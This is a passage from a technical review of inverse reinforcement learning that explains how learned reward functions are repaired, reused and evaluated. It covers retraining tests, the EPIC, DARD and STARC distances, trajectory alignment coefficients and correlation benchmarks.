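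The first repair extends Fu and colleagues' remedy for forgetting by training the discriminator on runs from all earlier policies, not just recent ones.

The second repair trains five policies and five discriminators, with each discriminator learning from a different policy's runs. The reward is the average of the discriminators' outputs. The policies make different mistakes, so together the discriminators learn about more states.

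The third fix occasionally replaces a policy with an untrained one, less often as training goes on. The discriminators therefore train repeatedly on the behaviour of policies that have learned little, which makes the final reward more likely to guide a new policy through the early stages of training.

For the ant, Sapora and colleagues measured the correlation between learned and true rewards in states that the learner visited. The full set of repairs also included a penalty on large network weights:

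| Training method | One policy | Five policies |
|---|---|---|
| No repairs | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Old runs only | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Resets only | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| All repairs | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| All repairs except old runs | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| All repairs except resets | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Resets made the largest difference. A larger reward network lowered the correlation, so the original network was probably large enough to represent the reward. New policies trained on the repaired rewards performed much better, but they still learned slowly on the walker and the ant.

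The remaining repair adds potential-based shaping to speed up training. An evolutionary algorithm creates 64 random variations of the potential Φ, trains a new policy with each, and moves Φ towards the variations that gave the highest returns under the learned reward over the course of training. Sapora and colleagues repeated this 300 times, for a total of 19,200 partial training runs. They argue that the extra computation is worthwhile when a simulator that takes little compute can reduce practice in the real world.

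The shaping term for the last step returns the potential to its starting value, so shaping leaves the total reward of every run unchanged. With this term, new policies matched or exceeded the expert on the hopper and the humanoid, and the ant scored thousands of points higher than without it. Training on shaped rewards also outperformed training on unshaped ones and behaviour cloning when the experimenters made 5% of actions random or changed the robots' limb lengths.

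In theory, the optimal value function is an ideal potential, because it makes the best action immediately apparent. But using the expert's learned value function slowed training on three of the four robots, possibly because it was accurate only in states that the expert visited. The evolved potential avoids this problem because the algorithm selects it for how well it helps new policies learn. However, the algorithm scores those policies by their return under the learned reward, so it cannot correct a reward that favours the wrong behaviour.

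### Learning one reward across several tasks

Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, split the reward into two parts. The task reward, which the learner knows, describes the goal, such as closing a drawer. The common-sense reward, which it has to infer, describes how a robot should behave whatever the task. One of their two examples rewards a robot arm for moving at a target speed v:

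r(s, s′) = −C × | distance moved from s to s′ − v |

The other sets a target for the size of the arm's actions. Both are far simpler than a realistic standard of good behaviour.

A version of AIRL first learned each common-sense reward from 60,000 expert trajectories of a single task with one target position. The policy trained alongside the reward learned the desired behaviour, but a new policy trained on the final reward did not, even with the same task and target. The learned speed reward had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true one. Harmless reward shaping can lower this correlation, but it cannot explain why retraining failed in an unchanged environment.

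When the demonstrations covered five target positions, new policies reached 82 to 93% of the desired speed at new positions in the same task. This experiment used 50,000 trajectories, fewer than the first, so the improvement came from the variety of the demonstrations. On other tasks, the new policies reached only 20 to 50% of the desired speed. A policy trained on the task reward alone reached about 40% in a later test, so the learned reward may have contributed nothing on those tasks.

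Demonstrations from six tasks, each with five targets, produced a reward that also worked on a new task:

| Training reward on the new task | Speed (target 0.8) | Action size (target 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.32 | 1.57 |
| Task reward and learned common-sense reward | 0.69 | 2.75 |
| Task reward and true common-sense reward | 0.81 | 2.95 |

For speed, the correlation with the true reward rose to 0.88. A pattern that sets the expert apart by chance in one task is unlikely to do so in all six, so training across tasks favours what the experts have in common. The method requires knowing each task's own reward. When Glazer and colleagues tried to learn the whole reward across tasks, the policy completed the new task in only about two thirds of attempts.

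They and McKinney and colleagues both used soft actor-critic for their robot experiments. Zhang and colleagues had found that rewards learned with soft actor-critic transfer badly, so the algorithm may be partly responsible for the failures. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Sapora and colleagues used PPO and their unrepaired rewards also failed.

### Rewards that overfit to the demonstrations

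*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this kind of overfitting in a task where a point moves across a plane to a central goal. Four demonstrations approached the goal from different directions. AIRL learned an X-shaped reward, high along the four paths and low everywhere else, which gave little guidance to a policy that started between the paths.

BC-IRL instead updates the reward based on how it affects the policy's training. The policy takes a reinforcement-learning step on the current reward, and the algorithm measures how far its actions then differ from the expert's. The algorithm then calculates how a small change in the reward would have altered that step, and adjusts the reward to bring the policy closer to the expert. In the point task, the learned reward rose towards the goal from every direction.

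The table gives the squared distance from the goal at the end of a run, so lower is better:

| Method | Policy trained with the reward | New policy, familiar starts | New policy, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |
| Exact maximum-entropy IRL | none | 0.30 | 0.36 |

Guided cost learning produced the best original policy but the worst reward. AIRL's reward passed the retraining test from familiar starting points but did badly from new ones, although results from the new ones varied widely across three runs. With three times the training, a policy using AIRL's reward also came within 0.08 of the goal. The reward favoured the right destination, but its flat regions made that destination hard to find.

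Szot and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to reach goals inside a cube with sides of 0.2 metres, then enlarged the cube to test the rewards. With sides of 0.4 metres, new policies trained on AIRL's reward succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 57% for AIRL's original policy. That advantage disappeared at 0.55 metres, where the new policies succeeded 34% of the time and the original 38%. New policies trained on BC-IRL's reward still succeeded 76% of the time at that size. However, BC-IRL needs the expert's actions and works only with reinforcement-learning algorithms whose updates it can differentiate, which excludes soft actor-critic.

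### Rewards that can train new policies

One way to keep the reward from changing while a policy trains is to finish learning the reward first. *FMP* (Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) trained a generative model on human movement and froze it. Given a humanoid robot's recent motion, the model generates a more natural version, and the policy earns more reward the closer its motion is to that version. The same frozen model helped to train new policies for several tasks, whereas an adversarial discriminator would have needed retraining for each policy. The model covers only the style of movement, so engineers still had to write a reward for each task's goal.

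Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, obtained good retraining results with language models. Developers often tune such models by reinforcement learning on a reward model trained on people's preferences between answers. The team tried to reconstruct that reward from answers given by the model before and after tuning. They assumed that tuning changes the probability of each answer to a prompt as follows:

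P_tuned(answer) = P_start(answer) × exp(R(answer)/β)/Z

Here β sets how strongly tuning keeps the model close to its starting point, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If tuning raises the probability of answer A from 10% to 30% and lowers the probability of B from 10% to 5%, then R(A) − R(B) = β ln 6, or about 1.8β. The reward network learns these differences, without using Z or the answers' probabilities, by picking out the tuned model's answer from a set that also contains four answers from the starting model.

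Beigi and colleagues used five known reward models as true rewards. The rank correlation between reconstructed and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. They then tuned a new copy of the starting model on each reconstructed reward, using the same training settings as for the original tuned models. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the new model's answers to the original tuned model's in 45.8 to 49.2% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference. It preferred the untuned model's answers in 18.2%. The average true reward was 2.15 before tuning, 4.55 for the original tuned models and 4.41 for the new ones, so the new models recovered about 94% of the improvement.

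This was easier than the robot tests, partly because the new model began as a copy of the known starting model. The reward network had trained on that model's answers, so its scores were informative from the first step, whereas a randomly initialised robot policy often begins in states about which the reward network has learned little. The two sets of answers also came from fixed models, so the reward did not need updating as the policy changed.

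The language model's task was also simpler, because the reward applies to a whole answer and the learner does not have to separate it from the value of later states. The tuned model had been trained to maximise a reward, much as the method assumes, whereas a human demonstrator may have no such reward. The team could also collect as many answers as they needed. Increasing the data from 5,000 to 50,000 pairs raised the rank correlation from 0.79 to 0.89.

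A reward can pass this test even if it only encodes how tuning changed the model. Under the assumed formula, the logarithm of P_tuned/P_start is a reward that reproduces the tuned model when training starts from the same model and β is scaled to match. Passing therefore shows that the network captured the effect of tuning, but not that the reward would suit a different starting model. Likewise, in the robot tests, the reward λ log π(a|s), where π is the demonstrator's policy, would reproduce that policy in the original environment, so only retraining under changed conditions can show that a reward transfers.

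### When only the policy matters

A poor reward may not matter if the policy already behaves well. McKinney and colleagues accept this for a policy that only has to work passably in its exact training environment, since users can discard the reward. But they argue that the method should then count as policy learning, with the reward only an aid to training. After their almond-pouring experiment, Finn and colleagues had suggested keeping the policy and discarding the reward.

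Learning an explicit reward may not be the best way to obtain the policy. Beigi and colleagues compared their method with direct preference optimisation, which trained a model to prefer the tuned model's answers over the starting model's without a separate reward network. That model's answers won 49.6% of comparisons with the original, slightly more than the 48.1% for models trained on the reconstructed reward.

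Discarding the reward is reasonable if the environment will stay the same and someone can check the policy's behaviour directly. Policy training must also stop when the reward updates stop, because further optimisation could exploit errors in the final reward. A poor reward matters if engineers later use it to train a different robot or use it with a stronger learning algorithm, or if someone interprets it as a description of what the demonstrator wanted.

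## Checking a learned reward without a true one

The retraining test is slow, and it examines a learned reward only through the behaviour of one policy in one environment. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give the example of a user who ranks three states A, B, C and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. A new policy trained on this reward goes to A, as it should. If A later becomes unreachable, the policy goes to C, which the user ranks last.

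Other checks examine the reward function itself by comparing it with another reward, demonstrations kept out of training, a person's ranking of trajectories, or a person's expectations about particular states.

### EPIC: removing shaping before comparing

Averaging the differences between two rewards is a poor way to compare them, because multiplying a reward by 100 changes every value and no behaviour. Potential-based shaping causes the same problem. Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), the method of Gleave and colleagues, removes both effects. It needs two reward functions and a set of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and a next state. The first step puts each reward into a standard form:

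C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

S, A and S′ are random draws from the data, with S and S′ drawn independently. Shaping adds −Φ(s) to the first term and also to R(s, A, S′), which the formula subtracts, so the two cancel. The potential of s′ cancels in the same way.

For example, suppose there are two states, A and B, and the true reward is 1 for arriving in B. With γ = 0.9, a potential of 10 in B and 0 in A changes the reward considerably, but both versions have the same standard form:

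| Move | True reward | Shaped reward | Standard form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| A to B | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| B to A | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
| B to B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The second step computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standard forms over the transitions, and turns it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 if the rewards are perfectly correlated, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites. In the example the distance is 0, whereas the original columns would have given 0.38.

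Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits regret. Following the optimal policy for reward R_B costs at most this much true return under R_A:

16K‖R_A‖₂ D/(1 − γ)

‖R_A‖₂ is the typical size of the rewards, and K, which is at least 1, grows when the transitions cover the two optimal policies poorly. The guarantee is weak in practice. If all rewards are 1 or −1, γ is 0.99 and K is 1, the limit is 1,600D. No policy can lose more than 200 under these conditions, so the guarantee is useful only if D is below 0.125.

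In experiments, the distance was more useful than the bound suggests. Gleave and colleagues learned rewards for the maze that Fu and colleagues had used to test AIRL, and trained new policies on them:

| Reward | Distance, random runs | Distance, random and expert runs | True return of new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from labelled rewards | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
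| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, with actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

The policies trained alongside the AIRL rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, close to the best possible, so the fault showed up in the distance but not in those policies' scores. The state-only reward worked in this maze in Fu and colleagues' experiments, so the failure may come from the training settings rather than AIRL's design.

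EPIC can miss any error that lies outside the transitions supplied to it. Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to make EPIC fail in this way. Mirage equals the true reward except near one remote state, where it is higher than at the goal. Random runs rarely reach that state and expert runs almost never do, so the EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward is close to zero when computed from either kind of run alone. But a policy trained on Mirage does badly on the true reward.

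### DARD and STARC: using the environment's dynamics

EPIC's standard form pairs states at random, so it includes moves that are physically impossible. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, describe a home robot that teleports across a room. A reward network has never seen such a move, so its output there is arbitrary, yet it affects the distance. Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), draws next states from a model of the environment:

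C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Here S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is one that can follow s′. The last term may still pair an S′ with an S″ that cannot follow it, but the two are at least close together. DARD then uses the same Pearson distance as EPIC.

On a simulated robot arm, Wulfe and colleagues compared a reward learned from labelled rewards with one learned from comparisons. Policies trained on them earned 82.3 and 32.8, respectively. With transitions from random actions, the EPIC distance to the true reward was slightly smaller for the worse reward (0.165) than for the better one (0.182). The DARD distance ranked them correctly (0.064 for the worse and 0.050 for the better), though by a small margin given the large difference in performance.

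For a state-only reward g, both standard forms become much simpler:

EPIC: γ[g(s′) − average of g over the data]

DARD: γ[g(s′) − average of g over states that can follow s]

EPIC therefore never evaluates a state-only network on an impossible move, so the main argument for DARD no longer applies. DARD's form also explains a weakness that Wulfe and colleagues found. When steps are short and the reward is smooth, all the states that can follow s have nearly the same reward. If a robot moves 1 centimetre per step and its reward is minus its distance from the goal in metres, those rewards differ by at most 0.02, and network errors of that size can dominate the comparison.

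Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, developed a family of distances that also remove an ambiguity described earlier, in which two rewards differ for particular next states but have the same average over them. EPIC and DARD treat these as different rewards, but STARC does not. One version uses the standard form

C(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s)

where V is the value function of any fixed policy under R. This is that policy's advantage. STARC then scales both results to the same size and measures the distance between them.

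A small STARC distance between two rewards limits the harm from optimising one in place of the other, for all pairs of policies, not only optimal ones. A large distance guarantees that some such optimisation would do substantial harm. EPIC lacks this second guarantee because it ignores the environment's dynamics. For instance, if every action leads to a uniformly random state, all policies are equally good under any state-only reward. The STARC distance between any two such rewards is therefore zero, but the EPIC distance can be positive.

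STARC suits an environment that will stay the same, while EPIC's stricter comparison makes sense if the dynamics might change. STARC can also be hard to estimate. In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026) measured a STARC distance of 0.67 between the half-cheetah's true reward and a shaped copy of it, which should in theory be 0. The distance from the true reward to one with an added bonus for an unrelated goal was smaller, at 0.25.

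### Comparing learned rewards with one another

All three distances need a reference reward. If none exists, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards learned by different methods or from different data. They argue that rewards in larger groups are more likely to be correct because several methods produced a similar result.

The argument fails when the methods share a source of error. For example, the cost maps learned from the Milton Keynes driving data all contained false obstacles where the demonstrations stopped. The distance between two such maps would be small in those places, even though both maps were wrong there.

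Disagreement between two learned rewards proves that at least one is wrong, even when the true reward is unknown. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so the distances from two learned rewards to the true one must add up to at least the distance between them. If two networks are 0.6 apart, at least one of them is 0.3 or more from the true reward. A small distance doesn't prove that either network is right, because both could be far from the true reward.

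### Predicting demonstrations kept out of training

Researchers can test a learned reward without knowing the true one by fitting it to some of the demonstrations and measuring how well it predicts the rest. One measure is the average log-probability of the held-out demonstrations under the maximum-entropy model. Another is how closely the best trajectory under the learned reward matches the demonstrator's. Both measures detect a network that has memorised its training data.

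*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) describes the largest case, a route model for a road network with 200 million states, each a stretch of road. The reward does not depend on the destination, so the system can compute it once for every road, store it, and find the best route for each request by ordinary graph search. A learned policy would have to run at every step of every requested route.

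Barnes and colleagues compared recommended routes with the ones people took. For driving worldwide, the proportion of exact matches rose from 42.8% with a hand-designed cost (travel time plus penalties) to 49.6% with the learned reward. This is the gain of about 16% mentioned earlier, and the 24% gain was for two-wheelers. The average overlap, which is the number of road segments the two routes share divided by the number that appear in either, rose less, from 69.1% to 72.1%.

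The choice of measure can change which reward looks better. In a smaller set of cities, a sparse linear reward matched 49.3% of driving routes exactly and a neural network matched 46.3%. But the average negative log-probability of the real routes, where lower is better, was 26.7 for the linear reward and 3.6 for the network. Exact matching depends only on the top route, whereas log-probability heavily penalises a model that gives high probability to wrong routes. Combining the two rewards gave the best result on both measures, with 50.3% exact matches and an average negative log-probability of 2.9.

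The trips came from people using the app's navigation. Some drivers probably followed its existing suggestions, so a match may partly reflect those suggestions rather than the drivers' own preferences. If so, the hand-designed cost had an advantage, and the measured gain may be an underestimate.

Accurate prediction of held-out demonstrations is weak evidence that a learned reward is right about behaviour no demonstration contains. Suppose a model predicts that 0.3% of trips take a dangerous shortcut, and no trip in the test data does. Lowering the shortcut's reward until the model predicts almost no one takes it raises the average log-probability by only 0.003, so the test barely distinguishes a slightly bad shortcut from a catastrophic one. The test also cannot distinguish between rewards that produce the same policy, so a reward that merely restates the demonstrator's policy scores as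 well as the true one. Demonstrations from a different environment would be a harder test.

### Good scores that do not carry over

*Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) reviews how researchers evaluate rewards learned from people who interact with robots. Measuring how well a learned reward predicts people's choices requires no true reward, but the result depends on which choices are in the test set. Most studies instead simulate a user with known weights on a few features, then measure how similar the learned weights are to the true ones, or how much true reward the resulting behaviour earns.

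Wilde and Alonso-Mora showed that both of these can mislead. In one example, a robot plans a path to a goal, and the user gives equal weight to a short path and a smooth one. Two estimates are equally close to the true weights, but which one gives the better path depends on the goal:

| Estimated weights (short, smooth) | Similarity to true weights | Regret, first goal | Regret, second goal |
|---|---|---|---|
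| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0 |

They also proved that, in the worst case, weights almost identical to the true ones can lose an unlimited amount of reward. In simulations, they compared how well random weights did on one problem with how well they did on others of the same type. The average rank correlation was 0.45 for navigation, 0.76 for driving and 0.80 for serving drinks.

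Comparing weights doesn't make sense for reward networks, because two networks with very different weights can compute the same function. The result about transfer does apply to them, so a policy that does well in one retraining test is weak evidence about the next environment, and a reward meant for reuse needs several such tests. Wilde and Alonso-Mora drew their weights at random instead of learning them, so their correlations don't show how often real algorithms run into this problem.

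### Comparing the reward's ranking with a person's

Muslimani and colleagues use people's rankings of trajectories in the trajectory alignment coefficient, a version of Kendall's tau that handles ties. A person compares pairs of trajectories, and the learned reward ranks the same pairs by return. The coefficient is

σ = (P − Q)/√[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

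In the driving example, a person ranks success above idling and idling above crashing. The learned reward ranks success first, crashing second and idling third. Both rankings put success above idling and above crashing, but they order idling and crashing differently, so P is 2 and Q is 1. There are no ties, so the coefficient is (2 − 1)/√(3 × 3) = 1/3.

The coefficient ignores how far apart the returns are. If success has a return of 10 and idling 0, then crash returns of −50 and −1 both give a coefficient of 1. Muslimani and colleagues also let people rank distributions of trajectories, which can reveal the difference. A policy that succeeds half the time and crashes half the time has an average return of −20 if a crash returns −50, and 4.5 if it returns −1. A person who prefers idling to this policy therefore disagrees with the second reward.

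An error in the learned reward can also go unnoticed because none of the ranked trajectories exposes it. Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking trajectories that look different, such as those from agents partly trained on different rewards. In their test problem, a small grid where an agent has to find food and water, coefficients computed from 12 trajectories correlated highly with those from 1,200.

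Muslimani and colleagues then asked 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners to choose between pairs of hand-written rewards for this problem. A choice counted as successful if agents trained on the chosen reward outperformed those trained on the other. Participants chose successfully 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions and 93% when they also saw the coefficients. The paper reports this as a 41% improvement. The "expert" ranking behind the coefficients came from the task's own performance measure, so the study shows how useful the coefficient is when the ranking is accurate. The study also did not account for the time needed to produce a ranking.

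### How many comparisons the coefficient needs

A dozen trajectories may not be enough for a harder task. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write reward functions for a racing game and used the coefficient to choose which ones to train agents on. A model that interprets images and driving data then compared the agents. Its judgments matched those of human experts 74% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 79% of the time.

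Ma and colleagues later tested whether the reward with the higher coefficient produced the preferred agent. With few comparisons, the coefficient predicted the preferred agent only slightly better than guessing, and it became clearly better only after about 100 of the 400 comparisons. The test may overstate the coefficient's accuracy, because the 400 comparisons used for the test included those used to calculate the coefficient. In the original experiments, the system collected only 10 comparisons per round for at most four rounds, so the filter probably helped little.

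*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a more demanding study, in which another 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents landed on the target pad 63% of the time with rewards from the six participants who saw the coefficient, and 20% of the time with rewards from the five who did not. Because the groups were so small, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Participants who saw the coefficient still adjusted their weights an average of 44 times.

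That effort led Muslimani, Du and colleagues to train rewards on the coefficient directly. Like the ranks in R4, the coefficient gives no gradient, so they replaced it with a smooth version, Soft-TAC:

average of y × tanh(α[G(τ₁) − G(τ₂)])

The label y is 1 if the person preferred τ₁ and −1 if they preferred τ₂, and α sets how sharply the function rises. Soft-TAC differs most from T-REX's pairwise loss on pairs where the network strongly disagrees with the label. If the network gives the preferred trajectory a return 3 lower than the other's and α is 1, the gradient's magnitude is 0.95 under T-REX's loss and 0.01 under Soft-TAC. Labels that strongly contradict the network therefore have little effect on training under Soft-TAC. This helps if those labels are mistakes, but harms learning if the network is wrong.

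The two losses performed almost equally when used to learn neural rewards from human ratings of a simulated hopping robot. Policies earned 1,011 with Soft-TAC and 991 with the pairwise loss, compared with 2,540 when trained on the true reward. Soft-TAC did better in Gran Turismo, with an average lap time of 270.7 seconds against 277.7, but that experiment involved learning only one weight of the reward.

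### PPAC: generating the ranking automatically

Wang and colleagues wanted a finer measure that requires less ranking by people. Their policy preference alignment coefficient (PPAC) starts from pairs of trajectories, each with a preferred and a rejected run from the same start state. The method has four steps:

1. It estimates the expert's action values Q from the preferred runs, and copies a weaker policy from the rejected ones.
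2. It improves the weaker policy in small steps, each time giving more probability to actions with higher Q, until the policy matches the expert. This produces a series of policies in which each should be better than the last.
3. It runs these policies from the start states and ranks them by their average return under the reward being tested.
4. It computes Spearman's rank correlation between this ranking and the order in which the policies were produced, and averages the result over the start states.

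Wang and colleagues tested both coefficients on a grid puzzle with a key and a door, and on the half-cheetah. They altered the true reward by adding shaping, which is harmless, or a bonus for an unrelated goal:

| Reward | Trajectory alignment, both tasks | PPAC, grid puzzle | PPAC, half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Shaped copy | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small unrelated bonus | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
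| Large unrelated bonus | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

This comparison is unfavourable to the trajectory alignment coefficient. Every pair contained one run from an expert and one from a mediocre policy, so a reward only had to rank the expert run higher in each pair to score 1. Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking more varied runs, which would have been a harder test.

PPAC depends on the order of its policies, which no person checks. Wang and colleagues prove that each policy improves on the last if Q is exact, but they acknowledge that scarce data can make the estimate of Q unreliable. PPAC also treats the preferred runs as optimal, so it favours rewards that agree with the expert and cannot show whether a reward would rank better behaviour above the expert's. Wang and colleagues note that a high score validates a reward only within the range of the trajectories supplied.

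### Inspecting the network

A person can also look at what the network responds to. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the output. One kind shows the gradient of the reward with respect to each pixel. Another shows how much the reward changes when the information in one region at a time is removed. Both need only the trained network and some example states.

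These maps can show that a network relies on something irrelevant, such as a score display or a shadow. In a gridworld where the network saw images of both the current and the next state, it relied mainly on the next one. Michaud and colleagues concluded that it had learned to compute the reward differently than they expected.

A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, so a saliency map based on gradients can miss the most important input. Suppose a cart-pole reward is 1 minus the square of the pole's angle. When the pole is upright, the gradient with respect to the angle is zero, so the map wrongly shows the angle as irrelevant. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), which studied saliency maps for policies, recommends using them to generate hypotheses and testing each one by changing the environment.

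For reward networks, Michaud and colleagues test hypotheses with constructed inputs, including states that may never occur naturally. For example, to check whether a driving reward penalises collisions, one can add a car to the vehicle's path in a recorded scene and see whether the reward falls. This method can test states missing from the demonstrations, but only those that someone thinks to construct. A reward that looks odd may also be harmless, because shaping can make two equivalent rewards look very different. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) describes attempts to simplify a reward with such equivalence transformations before inspecting it. It also describes attempts that use decision trees, which are easier to read but can perform worse.

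In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight plausibility tests, applied them to hand-designed rewards from 19 publications, and found several common faults. Such tests compare what a reward implies with what a reasonable person would accept, so one can apply them to a reward network by scoring a few chosen trajectories. Under the true returns in the driving example, driving has a higher expected return than parking even if almost one trip in six ends in a crash. No sensible passenger would accept that risk, so the crash penalty is far too small, even though the returns rank the three outcomes correctly.

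One of the eight tests is whether the reward unintentionally encourages undesired behaviour. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that nobody can check this by hand in a domain as complex as driving, and suggests starting from software that generates critical traffic scenarios automatically. Such software could find dangerous situations an engineer would not think of, but someone would still have to judge which behaviour in them deserves the higher reward.

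## Do learned rewards score good trajectories above bad ones?

Tao and Cao required a learned reward to give good trajectories larger returns than bad ones, but they never measured whether theirs did. Other researchers have measured this in benchmarks where the true reward is known. The results vary widely between methods, and training on a reward that ranks trajectories well can still produce a bad policy.

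### Classifying whole trajectories

Chen and colleagues tested LFIRL and eight other methods, including AIRL and IQ-Learn, in simulation on pushing a T-shaped block (Push-T) and turning a pen with a robot hand. For each task, they assembled equal numbers of high- and low-quality trajectories, scored them with each learned reward, and used the scores to classify them, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

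Offline ML-IRL, a maximum-likelihood method that learns from a fixed dataset, classified only 42.67% of the Push-T trajectories correctly. The standard deviation over five runs was 1.20, so every run must have been below 50%. On the pen task, the same method averaged 66%, but its accuracy varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 12.43.

Chen and colleagues conclude that LFIRL's reward captures meaningful differences in behaviour. This conclusion depends heavily on how they produced the low-quality trajectories, which they do not explain. A reward for merely touching the block would separate successful runs from random movements, but not from runs that push the block almost into place.

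### Agreement at single steps

The same study compared learned and true rewards on individual state–action pairs. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two follow a straight line, and Spearman's measures how well their orderings agree. Each cell gives Pearson's coefficient first:

| Method | Average of six tasks | Push-T | Pen |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFIRL | 0.77 / 0.85 | 0.72 / 0.81 | 0.79 / 0.85 |
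| AIRL | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.69 / 0.74 | 0.75 / 0.71 |
| IQ-Learn | 0.53 / 0.64 | 0.48 / 0.65 | 0.47 / 0.62 |
| Offline ML-IRL | 0.47 / 0.54 | 0.45 / 0.53 | 0.53 / 0.43 |

LFIRL had the highest score on five of the six tasks by each measure. Offline ML-IRL classified trajectories worse than chance on one task, Push-T, yet had a clearly positive correlation there, so agreement at single steps does not guarantee agreement about whole trajectories.

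A learned reward that correlates perfectly with the true reward at single steps can still rank trajectories wrongly when they differ in length. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus 1. A good run earns a true reward of 0.5 on each of 50 steps, and a bad run earns 0.1 on each of 100 steps. Without discounting, the true returns are 25 and 10, but the learned returns are 75 and 110, so the learned reward scores the bad run higher.

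Some of IQ-Learn's low score may reflect harmless shaping, which Chen and colleagues did not remove before comparing the rewards, as EPIC would.

In the three mazes, LFIRL's correlations were also a poor guide to how well new policies performed:

| Maze | Pearson / Spearman | Success of new policies |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.83 / 0.91 | 98% |
| Medium | 0.76 / 0.82 | 39% |
| Large | 0.84 / 0.87 | 31% |

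The learned reward for the large maze matched the true reward about as well as the one for the small maze did, but success was less than a third as frequent. Larger mazes are harder to explore under any reward, which probably explains part of the drop.

### Agreement over whole episodes

IQ-Learn's average Pearson correlation of 0.53 is far below the 0.99 that Garg and colleagues reported for the method on the simulated hopper, but the two figures come from different tasks and compare different quantities. Garg and colleagues added up the rewards in each episode and correlated the totals. A hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so longer episodes tend to have higher returns under the true reward and under almost any learned reward that is positive on average.

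This effect can hide a complete lack of correlation at single steps. Suppose episode lengths are spread evenly between 100 and 1,000 steps. The true reward averages 3.5 per step and the learned reward averages 1. Both vary randomly from step to step with a standard deviation of 1, independently of each other. Their correlation is 0 at single steps but 0.996 between episode totals.

Garg and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 on cart-pole, but a nearly constant positive reward would do as well there. Their correlation of 0.86 on half-cheetah is more informative because half-cheetah episodes normally all have the same length. They also report 0.92 for landing a simulated spacecraft and 0.67 for the video game Pong.

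On the hopper, GAIL's reward reached 0.90, though episode length alone could explain much of this. SQIL, which gives a reward of 1 to demonstrated steps and 0 to the learner's own, reached 0.72.

### Ordering steps within random trajectories

A new policy acts almost at random at first, so the reward has to distinguish slightly better random behaviour from slightly worse. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harder this is than ordering the steps of an expert's run. Its network takes two camera images and a written goal, and learns which of two moments in a robot task has the higher reward. The method is not IRL, because the network learns from known rewards.

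The network was tested on new trajectories, ten from an expert and ten from a random policy for each task. Within each trajectory, Kendall's tau was used to compare the order of the steps by predicted reward with their order by true reward. Agreement was much lower for the random trajectories, although the network had trained on both kinds. Rewards in a random trajectory stay low, so their order depends on small differences.

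For the training tasks, tau averaged 0.82 overall and 0.94 on expert trajectories. If the overall figure weights expert and random trajectories equally, tau averaged about 0.70 on the random ones. On closing a drawer, a task the network was not trained on, tau was 0.47 overall and 0.72 on expert trajectories. Krack and colleagues attribute the low overall figure to the random trajectories, where the true reward was almost always zero while the network's predictions kept changing.

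High agreement on expert trajectories is also weaker evidence of a useful reward than it seems. An expert usually makes steady progress, so a reward that only rose with elapsed time would order most steps correctly while giving a new policy no guidance.

### One misplaced trajectory in a thousand

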